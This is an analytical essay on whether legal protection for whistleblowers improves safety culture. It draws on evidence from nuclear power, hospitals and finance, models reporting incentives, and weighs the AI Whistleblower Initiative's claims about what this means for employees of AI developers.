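# Whistleblower protection and safety culture: evidence from other industries and what it means for AI developers

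## What whistleblowing, legal protection and safety culture mean

Whistleblowing is a worker's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The worker may be an engineer who has found a faulty weld, a bank analyst under pressure to slant his research, or a researcher at an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) who believes that colleagues skipped a safety test. Many countries forbid employers to punish workers for such reports, and some governments pay for the reports. The usual argument for these laws is that, in individual cases, they help bring a hidden danger to light and let the person who revealed it keep her job. Campaigners now also claim that protecting whistleblowers makes the whole company safer, more honest and better at its work. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation, finance and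 pharmaceuticals.

### Who reports, and to whom

Most researchers use the definition in Near and Miceli's 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence*, which describes whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people who may be able to do something about them. The practice need not break any law. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop it themselves, so they have to tell someone else. People whose job is to find faults can also be whistleblowers. Near and Miceli cite a US Defense Department auditor who said that his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts.

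*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists three audiences for a worker's concern: the employer, a government body and the public, usually through the press. Reports to the employer are internal, and reports to the other two are outside reports. Some of the researchers whom Near and Miceli reviewed used "whistleblowing" only for outside reports, while others included any complaint that goes past the immediate supervisor. The wider usage fits how cases unfold, since many whistleblowers report internally first and go outside only when nothing happens. The audience can also determine whether a worker is legally protected, because some American statutes cover only workers who report to the proper authorities, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI.

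*Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026), a review of research on hospitals, places whistleblowing on a continuum that begins with incident forms and conversations with a line manager. A nurse who fills in a form after giving the wrong dose is doing routine reporting, but she becomes a whistleblower when she discloses wrongdoing because she thinks the ordinary channels are useless or unsafe.

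### Four arrangements that people confuse

People often use "whistleblower protection" loosely to mean several different things. The core one is a ban on retaliation, meaning any harm an employer does to a worker because she reported, from dismissal to a stalled promotion. A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or her old job back. The ban gives her a claim only after she has been harmed, and it restrains the employer only to the extent that he expects the claim to succeed.

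A reward programme pays whistleblowers a share of the money that a government recovers. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act, people who give financial regulators original information can receive a reward if it leads to a successful enforcement action. Rewards depend on a fine or recovery, so these programmes suit fraud better than dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

An internal hotline is a reporting channel inside the company, such as a phone line, web form or ombudsman. An employer can open one without promising anything to the people who use it. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* warns that procedures that work badly can discourage reports.

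Confidential error reporting has a different purpose, which is to help others learn from mistakes and near misses, often the reporter's own. The system hides the reporter's identity and limits punishment. It usually rests on what safety specialists call a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still disciplined for recklessness. *Safety Culture* (1991), an International Atomic Energy Agency report written by an advisory group, recommends the same balance for nuclear plants. It advises managers to treat errors as experience to learn from, discipline gross negligence and repeated failings, and never punish in a way that teaches people to hide errors.

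### What a retaliation claim must prove

Under the American default of at-will employment, employers can generally dismiss workers without a written contract "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Courts have made exceptions, especially for dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) notes that states recognise different exceptions and that employees struggle to prove them. Montana, unusually, has a statute that replaces at-will dismissal. No general federal law covers private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected them industry by industry, so each worker has to find a statute that applies and prove that it covers her.

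The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, investigates complaints under 25 such statutes. They share four elements, which OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) sets out on a single page:

1. The worker did something that the statute protects, such as reporting a hazard.
2. Someone involved in the decision against her knew or suspected it.
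3. The employer took an action that would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting.
4. The report and the action are connected.

The employer's knowledge can rest on inference. If somebody complains about the only lathe in a plant, the employer can guess that it was the lathe operator. The connection between the report and the employer's action is usually the hardest part to prove, and how strong it must be depends on the statute. Under the general workplace safety law, OSHA's manual for investigators requires evidence that the employer would not have acted but for the report. Under the environmental statutes, the report must have been a motivating factor. Under the laws for aviation, nuclear power and finance, it need only have been a contributing factor, and the employer then escapes liability only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.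 A factory worker who reports a missing guard rail therefore faces a harder test than an analyst who reports fraud.

Whistleblowers can struggle to win even under the easier test. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his views were his own. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him from the post. UBS let him go five to six months after the complaint as part of wider job cuts. There was also evidence that his manager had considered finding him another position. A jury awarded him $903,300, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jurors had not been required to find retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously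 held that the statute does not require such intent, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

The appeals court then set the verdict aside a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal, but the majority held that the report must actually have helped to cause it. The ruling cancelled the award and, according to Insurance Journal (2025), a further $1.77 million for legal bills. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025. According to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025), Murray had argued that at least ten other appeals courts use the broader reading. OSHA's manual also uses it, in almost the same words that the majority rejected.

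Managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report, so investigators look for indirect signs: an action soon after the report, open hostility, harsher treatment than colleagues received, or explanations that keep changing. Subtle retaliation leaves few of these signs. Unlike Murray's dismissal, a promotion that never comes has no date, and there are always respectable reasons for preferring somebody else. OSHA lists failure to promote, duller assignments and ostracism among possible adverse actions, but ostracism is generally unlawful only when it is severe or pervasive and the employer joins in or allows it. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is one person's guess, but it describes the kind of harm that the law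 protects against least well. Whether or not a court would find such retaliation illegal, colleagues who see it may keep quiet afterwards, which is known as a chilling effect.

### Where "safety culture" comes from

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the Chernobyl disaster. On 26 April 1986, operators at the plant's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. Staff treated the test as an electrical matter with no bearing on the reactor. They went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group and disabled automatic shutdowns that would have interrupted the test.

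That September the same advisory group reported its findings, which it stressed were provisional, in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). It attributed the accident to human errors and broken rules, combined with reactor features that amplified them. It concluded that plants should put a senior member of the operations staff in complete charge of safety and should supplement formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", used together with "the necessary disciplinary measures". The passage is about responsibility and discipline and does not mention workers who challenge their superiors.

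The group did not define the phrase until 1991, when it described safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In plainer terms, it is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals. By then the concept also allowed for dissent. The group called for a questioning attitude and asked whether junior staff could take a concern straight to the plant manager. It conceded that there was no consensus on the term's meaning, and predicted that every operator would answer, "But this is what we do already". RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, writes in *What is safety culture?* that there is still no universal definition.

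### How people measure it

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the IAEA group proposed to judge culture by its visible signs. The cheapest way to collect some of these is a survey in which staff say whether managers put safety before the schedule, or whether they themselves would admit a mistake. Researchers measure psychological safety, a team's belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or mockery, in much the same way. However, a worker who is afraid of her manager may also be afraid to answer honestly.

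Audits go deeper, because inspectors read records, watch people work and question staff at every level. The 1991 report includes pages of suggested questions, such as what an operator would do after finding an apparent mistake in a written procedure, and whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety. But a well-rehearsed company can still do well in an audit, and the group itself warned that good practices are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

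Accident rates measure the outcome that matters most, but severe accidents are so rare that a badly run site can go years without one. Chernobyl's fourth unit had run for three years before its accident and was, according to the 1986 report, the most successful reactor of its type. Regulators therefore also track less serious problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, overdue repairs and the time safety systems spend out of service.

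The number of reports workers make is easy to collect but easy to misread, because it depends on both how many problems they notice and what share they report. Company records show only the resulting count. If workers at one plant notice 100 problems in a year and report a tenth of them, the plant logs 10 reports. If workers at another notice 40 and report half, it logs 20. The second plant has twice as many reports but fewer than half as many problems, so ranking the plants by report count would put them in the wrong order.

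Managers can also lower the number of reported injuries without making work safer. OSHA's manual describes employers who discipline every injured worker regardless of fault, or who drug-test only those workers, and warns that the risk of retaliation may grow when managers' bonuses depend on low reported injury rates. The 1991 nuclear report treats the number of significant events as a warning sign, but a habit of reporting errors with no apparent consequences as evidence of a good attitude.

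Counts of reports are even harder to interpret in a study of legal protection, because a good law might change both *p*, the chance that a problem is reported, and *N*, the number of problems. It could raise *p* by making workers feel safer and lower *N* by deterring companies that expect to be reported. If *p* doubles and *N* halves, the count stays the same and the law looks useless. A count is informative only alongside a measure that doesn't depend on workers speaking up, such as deaths or the defects that outside inspectors find.

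### Does protection cause the culture?

The question is whether stronger protection causes a better safety culture or whether good companies simply have both. A conscientious chief executive may set up a trusted hotline, forbid reprisals and spend heavily on maintenance. Her company will then have strong protection and a good safety record, even if the protection did nothing to improve safety. Comparing companies can also understate the benefit of protection. Companies often tighten their whistleblowing rules after a scandal, so a survey taken the following year would find the best rules in the most troubled firms.

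Comparing companies at one moment cannot show whether good reporting channels produce a good safety culture or the reverse. Studying a change imposed from outside on some employers but not others comes much closer. Research of that quality is scarce in some fields. Järvinen and colleagues reviewed 14 hospital studies, ten of them purely qualitative, and called for designs that can test whistleblowing mechanisms more robustly. One of their main findings is that culture and leadership shape how well reporting channels work, which fits culture producing good channels at least as well as it fits the reverse.

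There are three competing views of legal protection for whistleblowers. Campaigners, including the AI Whistleblower Initiative, hold that it brings problems to light earlier, deters misconduct and has benefits beyond the reported case, such as trust, staff retention and better research. Others, drawing on research into psychological safety, hold that people speak up when they trust their leaders and that the law is at best a backstop. The third view is that protected disclosure can harm a company by encouraging mistaken accusations, leading employees to take complaints outside the company and making colleagues guarded with one another.

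They differ on four points. The first is whether protection raises reporting at all. A US government survey of federal employees, published in 1981, gives some reason to doubt that it does. About 80% of respondents named the chance that reporting would achieve something as one of their two most important motives, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli add that willingness to complain again was related to whether managers' attitudes seemed to have changed, but not closely related to retaliation. However, this evidence covers only stated motives and intentions, and only among public employees.

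Then there is the question of whether reporting reduces harm. A report fixes nothing until somebody acts on it, and some reports are wrong.

The camps also disagree about whether outside channels weaken inside ones. A regulator's hotline might divert complaints that managers could have settled in a week, or it might be the reason managers listen. How a company treats internal reports may also affect whether employees report outside it. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes companies that punish internal reports until someone feels morally obliged to go to the press or a government agency.

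The last dispute is over whether law can change culture. Wilson and colleagues say that protection can make a whole industry more open. Near and Miceli saw a dilemma for any organisation, because a whistleblower brings useful information but also challenges managers' right to decide, and condoning that challenge might end in "chaos and anarchy". The nuclear experts of 1991 offered support for both sides, writing that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture and also that the culture "flows down from actions by the senior management".

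## The case that protecting whistleblowers makes companies safer

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch argued that companies often respond to new whistleblower protection laws by improving their own reporting channels, so senior managers hear about problems earlier and can head off scandals. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies on raising concerns and lobbies the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. He said good reporting systems reduce misconduct, stop small problems from growing, and lead to "higher employee satisfaction, loyalty, with second order effects like improved research results and ...". AIWI's main campaign page, *AI Companies*, also includes safety among those second-order effects.

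*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a public letter signed by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes a narrower argument. The signatories wrote that AI developers know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argued, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a "culture of open criticism". They did not claim that companies would gain better research or more loyal staff, so a reader can accept their argument and still doubt AIWI's wider one.

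AIWI argues that many of the dangers of AI will be visible only to insiders, so employees are often the first people in a position to spot them and may be the only ones. Most insiders will take a concern to their employer first. AIWI cites figures from the US financial regulator's reward programme, where three-quarters of award winners had first tried to raise the matter internally. If the internal channel fails, managers lose their chance to act early and the public may learn of the danger only in a crisis. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022) similarly argues that good internal systems can help organisations of every kind avoid deaths and environmental damage.

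The argument that protecting whistleblowers benefits companies is also useful for persuading them. In a discussion under *Call on AI Companies*, a forum post about the campaign, AIWI ranked its methods of persuasion from gentlest to harshest: showing companies the business case, demands from employees, and public pressure.

### The evidence that AIWI cites

AIWI says that "substantial empirical evidence" supports these benefits. The evidence is reasonable for some of them and very thin for others.

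AIWI bases its claim that reporting channels uncover misconduct on a survey of 1,239 companies in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. According to AIWI, a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer, 2021) draws that figure from company representatives' answers to an online questionnaire. Blumer worked for EQS Group, which sells whistleblowing software and published the survey jointly with a Swiss university.

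The figure covers only companies that had a whistleblowing system and knew of a loss in 2020, so it doesn't compare companies with and without a system. The published percentages fit a group of about 235 companies, fewer than one in five of those surveyed. The figure also leaves out losses that nobody discovered, so a company that caught a petty thief through its hotline but missed a large fraud would count as having uncovered 100% of its losses. The survey also asked about the largest loss each system had uncovered since the company introduced it. In all four countries, more than half of the companies with a system said it had never uncovered any, from 53% in Germany to 73% in France.

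The survey's newest edition covers 2,200 companies. EQS Group's *Companies with established whistleblowing systems are more successful in limiting financial damage* (2025) reported that almost half of the companies affected by misconduct had uncovered a large share of their losses through reporting systems. Hauser, who led the project, called the results "clear evidence of the preventive effect", according to ACCESS Newswire's *Nearly 40% of Companies Have Experienced Organizational Misconduct*. But these companies had already suffered the losses they uncovered. Early discovery may keep losses small or deter later fraud, but a high rate of discovery doesn't show that fraud is rare.

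The best source on prevention in AIWI's list is Stubben and Welch (2020). *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed in the United States, using data from the hotline vendor NAVEX Global. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Because the study used records and controlled for differences between companies, it is clearly stronger evidence than managers' opinions. The result is still an association, and a well-run company might both attract more reports and incur fewer fines. US law already required all of these companies to have a reporting system, so the study compared how much people used those systems and cannot show what stronger legal protection would do. Only 8.1% of the reports concerned workplace safety, while more than half were about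 personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination.

AIWI's claim about employee satisfaction comes from the EQS survey, in which companies rated eight possible benefits of their systems on a four-point scale. They rated a better understanding of compliance highest. Higher employee satisfaction reached the top three only in Germany. The respondents represented companies that had chosen to set up a system, often because they were already convinced of its value, and they were guessing at how their colleagues felt.

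The claim that protecting whistleblowers improves innovation has the weakest support. AIWI attributes the quotation "improved research results, innovation, and safety" to a report by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which also backs AIWI's campaign. *The Business Case for 'Speaking Up'*, Transparency International's own introduction to that report, lists benefits to culture, brand, long-term value and growth. Altiorem's outline of the same report, *The business case for "speaking up"*, covers legal liability, compliance, reputation, culture and fraud, including a finding that organisations with hotlines had 50% lower fraud losses. Neither mentions research or innovation. The eight benefits in the EQS survey don't include innovation either, although AIWI cites that survey under the heading "Innovation Benefits".

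When the campaign began, Koch said in wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* that gains in satisfaction and innovation were "evidenced by shareholder action" at Google. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, had pressed Google to review its whistleblowing policies. This shows what one investor hoped for, but not whether Google's research would improve. The claim about innovation may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

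### How protection could prevent harm

A better argument for second-order benefits starts from how employees and managers respond to incentives. Campaigners seldom spell out the whole chain, but their claims imply something like this:

1. Protection reduces what an employee risks by speaking up.
2. More employees report hazards, and they do so sooner.
3. Leaving a hazard in place becomes more expensive for the company, on average, because somebody is more likely to expose it.
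4. Managers spend more on prevention.
5. Employees see the company fix problems and treat the people who raised them fairly.
6. They trust the company more, and the next person to notice a hazard is readier to speak.

The process reinforces itself, since trust leads to more reports. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* recommends that employers publish trends, outcomes and anonymised cases, because many people keep quiet for fear that reporting would achieve nothing. The process can also work in reverse, when a company sidelines someone for raising a concern and this discourages colleagues from speaking up.

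Even the first step, that protection leads more employees to report, is open to doubt. IZA World of Labor warns that a hotline policy with explicit promises of protection can remind employees of the dangers of reporting and make them less willing to do it. It adds that about 60% of empirical studies on internal whistleblowing ask people what they would do in hypothetical situations, and people may behave differently when their own jobs are at stake. AIWI acknowledges in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a policy alone does not make internal reporting safe, and it advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

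### Ten employees and a hazard

The chance that an employee will report a hazard can give managers a financial reason to fix it. Suppose that ten employees see a hazard that would cost the company $2 million to fix. If any of them reports it to outsiders, the company will lose $20 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Managers compare the $2 million with $20 million multiplied by the chance of a report, so fixing the hazard pays once that chance exceeds 10%.

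Let *q* be the probability that any one employee reports, and assume that each decides independently. The chance that all ten stay silent is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, so the chance *p* of at least one report is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

If *q* is 1%, then *p* is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The expected cost of waiting is about $1.9 million, slightly less than the cost of the repair, so the company waits. If a new law makes employees a little less afraid to report and *q* rises to 3%, the chance of a report rises to 26.3% and the expected cost of waiting to about $5.3 million. The company then fixes the hazard without anyone having reported it, even though each employee was still 97% likely to keep quiet.

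The example is favourable because the company starts so close to the threshold that a *q* of 1.05% would have been enough to change its decision. The same law would make no difference to a hazard that costs $1 million to fix, which the company would have fixed anyway, or to one that costs $10 million, which it would still leave alone. With a penalty of $20 million, raising *q* from 1% to 3% changes the decision only for hazards that cost between about $1.9 million and $5.3 million to fix. How much the law improves prevention depends on how many hazards fall within that range.

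### What the example takes for granted

The ten employees count as ten chances of a report only if they decide independently. In practice they may share a manager, a fear of losing valuable shares and a memory of what happened to the last person who complained. In the extreme case, where they all speak or all stay silent, the chance of a report is 3% and the company waits. Each may also assume that someone else will report the hazard. Managers can also influence how many employees know about it. When *q* is 3%, four independent witnesses give an 11.5% chance of a report, which is enough to make the repair worthwhile, but three give 8.7%, which is not. A cynical manager might therefore find it cheaper to restrict who knows about the hazard than to fix it.

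The example also assumes that somebody in charge knows about the hazard, realises that employees have become more willing to report it, and cares about the company's $20 million. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may gamble with the company's money. Other managers may not know about the hazard. At Chernobyl, staff thought of the fatal test as an electrical matter, and fear of exposure would hardly have made them more careful about a danger they did not see. When managers do not know about a danger, protection can help only if somebody actually reports it to them.

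The size of the penalty also matters, because a company that would lose less than about $7.6 million from a report waits even when *q* is 3%. A ban on retaliation does not create that penalty, which has to come from a regulator who can impose fines, a court that can award damages, or customers who leave. This is a serious gap for AI because, as Hilton and colleagues complained, ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. The AI whistleblower bill in the US Congress was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also protect people who report certain dangers that break no law, but as an employment law it would mainly raise *q* and leave the size of the penalty to regulators, courts and customers.

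In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that AI developers respond to protests from their own staff partly because they fear being seen as "the bad guys" and struggling to hire and keep talented people. If he is right, a whistleblower's report about a legal practice could still hurt a company's recruitment and retention, even without a fine. His argument rests on his reading of past campaigns, and this threat would weaken if good researchers became easier to replace.

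Finally, the penalty in the example comes from outside reports, whereas AIWI's campaign and most of its evidence concern internal ones. A complaint to a manager costs the company little beyond the repair. It has force because an employee who gets no answer may go to a regulator or a newspaper. Managers who hear about the hazard internally can then spend $2 million before they risk $20 million, and IZA World of Labor lists replacing outside reports with internal ones among the main benefits to firms. But complaints can also be buried in an internal channel, which would lower the chance of an outside report and let the company keep putting off the repair.

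### Why case counts would miss most of the benefit

If 100 companies each face the $2 million repair and *q* is 1%, they all wait, and about ten of the hazards end in a whistleblower case. If *q* rises to 3%, all 100 companies fix their hazards and there are no cases. Someone who judged the law by the number of cases would wrongly conclude that it had silenced whistleblowers.

The count is even more misleading in real industries, which contain a mixture of hazards. If we add another 100 companies for which the repair costs $10 million, they wait both before and after the change, and the number of cases among them rises from about ten to about 26. The total across all 200 companies rises from 19 to 26. The records show seven extra cases, but not that 100 hazards have disappeared.

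Campaigners therefore have a good reason not to judge protection by the number of cases. AIWI tells companies that a low number of reports is not necessarily good, and the hotline researchers, writing for NAVEX Global (2018), called a high number "a sign of health, not illness". But the same reasoning makes the claim hard to disprove, because a supporter can attribute a fall in cases to deterrence and a rise to courage. A fair test therefore needs measures that do not depend on reports, taken before and after protection changes. AIWI also wants companies to publish surveys of how much staff trust the reporting system, and the share of whistleblowers who leave after reporting. Those figures would help to show whether *q* is rising, but not whether managers are fixing more hazards as a result.

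## The case that trust and leadership matter more than legal protection

In the example of the ten employees, a new law raised each employee's chance of reporting a hazard from 1% to 3%. A good manager might raise it much further without any law, by asking what is going wrong and acting on the answers. On this view, whistleblowing is a sign that the culture has already failed, because someone with a concern found that she couldn't take it to the people around her.

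The argument is most persuasive for small, early doubts. After one heart operation, a patient was on a drip of lidocaine, an anaesthetic, instead of the blood thinner heparin. At least six professionals shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the wrong bag. People in that position ask a colleague about the bag when they expect a civil answer, and they don't consult an employment lawyer first.

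### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In the study that did most to start research on psychological safety, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) expected to find that hospital units with better leadership made fewer medication errors. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators counted drug errors that had harmed patients or could have, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential staff reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their teams, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes.

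Contrary to her expectations, units that rated their nurse manager more highly recorded more errors. Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the rate had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the manager's coaching, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The error rate was about as strongly related to ratings of how well the manager set direction, how well colleagues got on and how well the unit performed.

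Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. Several details support this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because staff volunteered them, but 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors that also turned up in chart reviews. Unpreventable drug reactions showed no relationship with leadership, and adjusting for how ill patients were did not weaken the main result. The second researcher's ranking also matched the order of the error rates except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish mistakes, while a nurse in the most authoritarian unit recalled feeling "on trial" before her manager after harming a patient.

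The study gives good reason to think that leadership raises *p*, the chance that somebody reports a problem, but it does not show that leadership lowers *N*, the number of problems. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected, and even the errors in the chart reviews were no rarer in well-led units. Eight units is also a very small sample. Answers to the survey questions most directly about willingness to report also suggested that leadership raises *p*, but their correlations with the error rate missed the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

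Differences between units count against the view that rules decide whether people speak. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson called the climate "very much a local phenomenon", which varied between groups of four to 20 people within the same hospital. Those groups have the same legal rights and written policies, so neither can explain why one group discusses its mistakes and another hides them.

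### Just culture and the problem of blame

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, developed the theory behind this view. He argued that most accidents have causes built into the way an organisation works, such as bad equipment or understaffing, and that managers can find these causes only if people report mistakes and near misses. People will report them only if they trust managers not to punish honest errors. Reason opposed a complete amnesty, because colleagues also lose trust when reckless people escape discipline. To help decide whether to punish someone, he recommended asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual would do little to prevent a repeat.

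Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objected that no clear line separates honest mistakes from recklessness. Somebody has to draw it, usually after learning how badly things turned out, so he thought who draws it mattered more than exactly where. A manager who might share the blame is a poor judge. Dekker later favoured a restorative approach, which starts by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it.

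Just culture fills a gap in whistleblower law. A ban on retaliation helps someone who reports a colleague's misconduct, but it does much less for a nurse who reports her own mistake, because her employer can say it disciplined her for the mistake, not the report. If she keeps quiet, the hospital loses a chance to learn what caused the mistake, such as two drugs that come in almost identical bags.

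### Silence without fear

Legal protection addresses the fear of punishment, but many people keep quiet because they expect that speaking up won't change anything, as the 1981 survey of US federal employees suggested. A review by Järvinen and colleagues found that hospitals commonly ignored concerns or failed to act on them. Staff often found the formal whistleblowing channels cumbersome and unreliable. Some had to turn complicated worries into documents that would stand up legally, and the review warns that such procedures can stifle concerns that are still vague. A company that responds to a new law by adding more procedure could therefore hear about fewer concerns.

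People can also be too busy to speak up. Observers who followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals recorded almost one problem per nurse per hour, such as missing supplies or medication. The nurses worked around 93% of these problems and mentioned only 7% to anyone even remotely in a position to fix the cause. These hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, and the nurses were experienced and committed, but they had little spare time and their profession expected them to cope alone. A stronger ban on retaliation would not have given them more time. However, missing supplies are very different from wrongdoing, and people may weigh a serious danger differently.

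Recent work fits the view that workplace climate matters, but it cannot show what causes what. Ollawa, Lawal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 385 radiographers in the UK for *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*. Those who had experienced more bullying found it harder to raise concerns and saw greater risks to patients. Once the researchers allowed for how hard people found it to speak up, bullying no longer predicted how much risk they saw. But the participants were volunteers who reported on the bullying they had experienced, their workplace and its dangers in a single questionnaire, so those who were unhappy at work may have rated everything worse.

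Most of this research concerns mistakes and everyday problems. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* covers a subject closer to whistleblowing. It reports that psychological safety and a good relationship with one's manager are key factors in whether employees feel able to raise ethical concerns.

### Can managers create psychological safety?

Since Edmondson's study, researchers have measured psychological safety in many kinds of workplace. A meta-analysis of their results found that it correlated with learning behaviour at 0.62 among individuals and 0.52 among teams. The correlation with work performance was 0.43 among individuals and 0.29 among teams, and the correlation with speaking up, measured only among individuals, was 0.31. These correlations are fairly strong for research on organisations.

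The link between psychological safety and performance is fragile, however. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when performance was measured subjectively and only 0.07 when it was measured objectively. It was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that weaker results were less likely to be published. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, which covers 217 studies, also found little consensus on how to measure the concept or what it includes.

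A field experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly divided about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis into three groups. Over six weeks in autumn 2021, the company encouraged managers in two of the groups to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member. Some received a one-page guide to asking what mattered to the employee as a person, such as career hopes or work-life balance, and the others received a guide to removing obstacles to the employee's work. Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

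The guide to personal needs raised the average psychological safety score by 2.2%, with the clearest benefit in teams that started with low scores. The guide to removing obstacles had a smaller average effect, which could have been due to chance. Managers could ignore the emails, so the meetings themselves may have had a larger effect than these averages show. But employees felt no more able to speak their minds in the organisation as a whole. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Castro and colleagues reported that the intervention worked particularly well for junior leaders and in majority-male teams.

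So a simple prompt can slightly improve how safe people feel with their own manager. The experiment did not measure whether it would lead anyone to report a danger, particularly to someone outside the team. Advocates of leadership, like advocates of legal protection, can therefore show changes in how employees feel more easily than changes in what companies fix.

### Does protection make companies more innovative?

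AIWI expects better research and more loyal staff as well as greater safety. Almost all the relevant evidence on innovation concerns team climate. In the meta-analysis, psychological safety correlated with creativity at only 0.13 among individuals and at 0.29 among teams. Castro and colleagues found that teams whose members felt safe voicing ideas tended to be more innovative. Their intervention also led employees to see their teams as more innovative. Neither finding involved a change in legal protection.

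The main exception is *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2012), which examined what happened to companies' patents after US state courts made exceptions to at-will employment. States adopted these exceptions in different years, so the study could compare changes in patenting where the law had changed with changes where it had not. Its main estimates use about 48,000 annual records from listed companies between 1977 and 1999, and adjust for company size, research spending, regional trends and the state economy. The study also measured the importance of each company's patents by how often later patents cited them.

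| Exception | What it forbids | Change in patents | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Dismissal in bad faith, for example to avoid paying an earned bonus | +12.2% | +18.8% |
| Public policy | Dismissal for acts in the public interest or for refusing to break the law | +6.7% | +8.2% |
| Implied contract | Dismissal without cause after the employer has implied that this will not happen | No significant effect | No significant effect |

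The good-faith exception, which 13 states adopted, had by far the strongest effect. The proposed mechanism is what economists call hold-up. An employee spends years on a risky invention, and once it succeeds, her employer can threaten to replace her unless she accepts a smaller share of the proceeds. If she expects this, she puts less effort into the invention. The paper gives the example of two video game developers who sued Activision in 2010, alleging that the company had fired them weeks before it owed them royalties on a hit game. Activision countersued and accused them of trying to steal the studio they ran.

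In the paper's model, a successful invention is worth *A* if the inventor stays. If the company replaces her, it can still earn a fraction *b* of that value. She then sues, wins with probability *μ* and receives damages equal to a fraction *c* of *A*. On average, a split leaves her with *μcA* and the company with (*b* − *μc*)*A*. By staying together they earn (1 − *b*)*A* more than they would apart, and the model assumes that they divide this extra amount equally. Her share of the invention's value is therefore

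*s* = *μc* + (1 − *b*)/2

Suppose that an invention is worth $10 million, that a replacement for the inventor could deliver 80% of that value, and that a court would award her half the invention's full value in damages. If she has no chance of winning in court, her share is 10%, or $1 million. If a new law gives her a 40% chance of winning, her share rises to 30%, or $3 million. She never has to sue, because the company does better by keeping her and paying her more. Since she now gets 30 cents of each extra dollar the invention is worth, instead of 10, she works harder on the risky project, and such projects become more attractive to the company.

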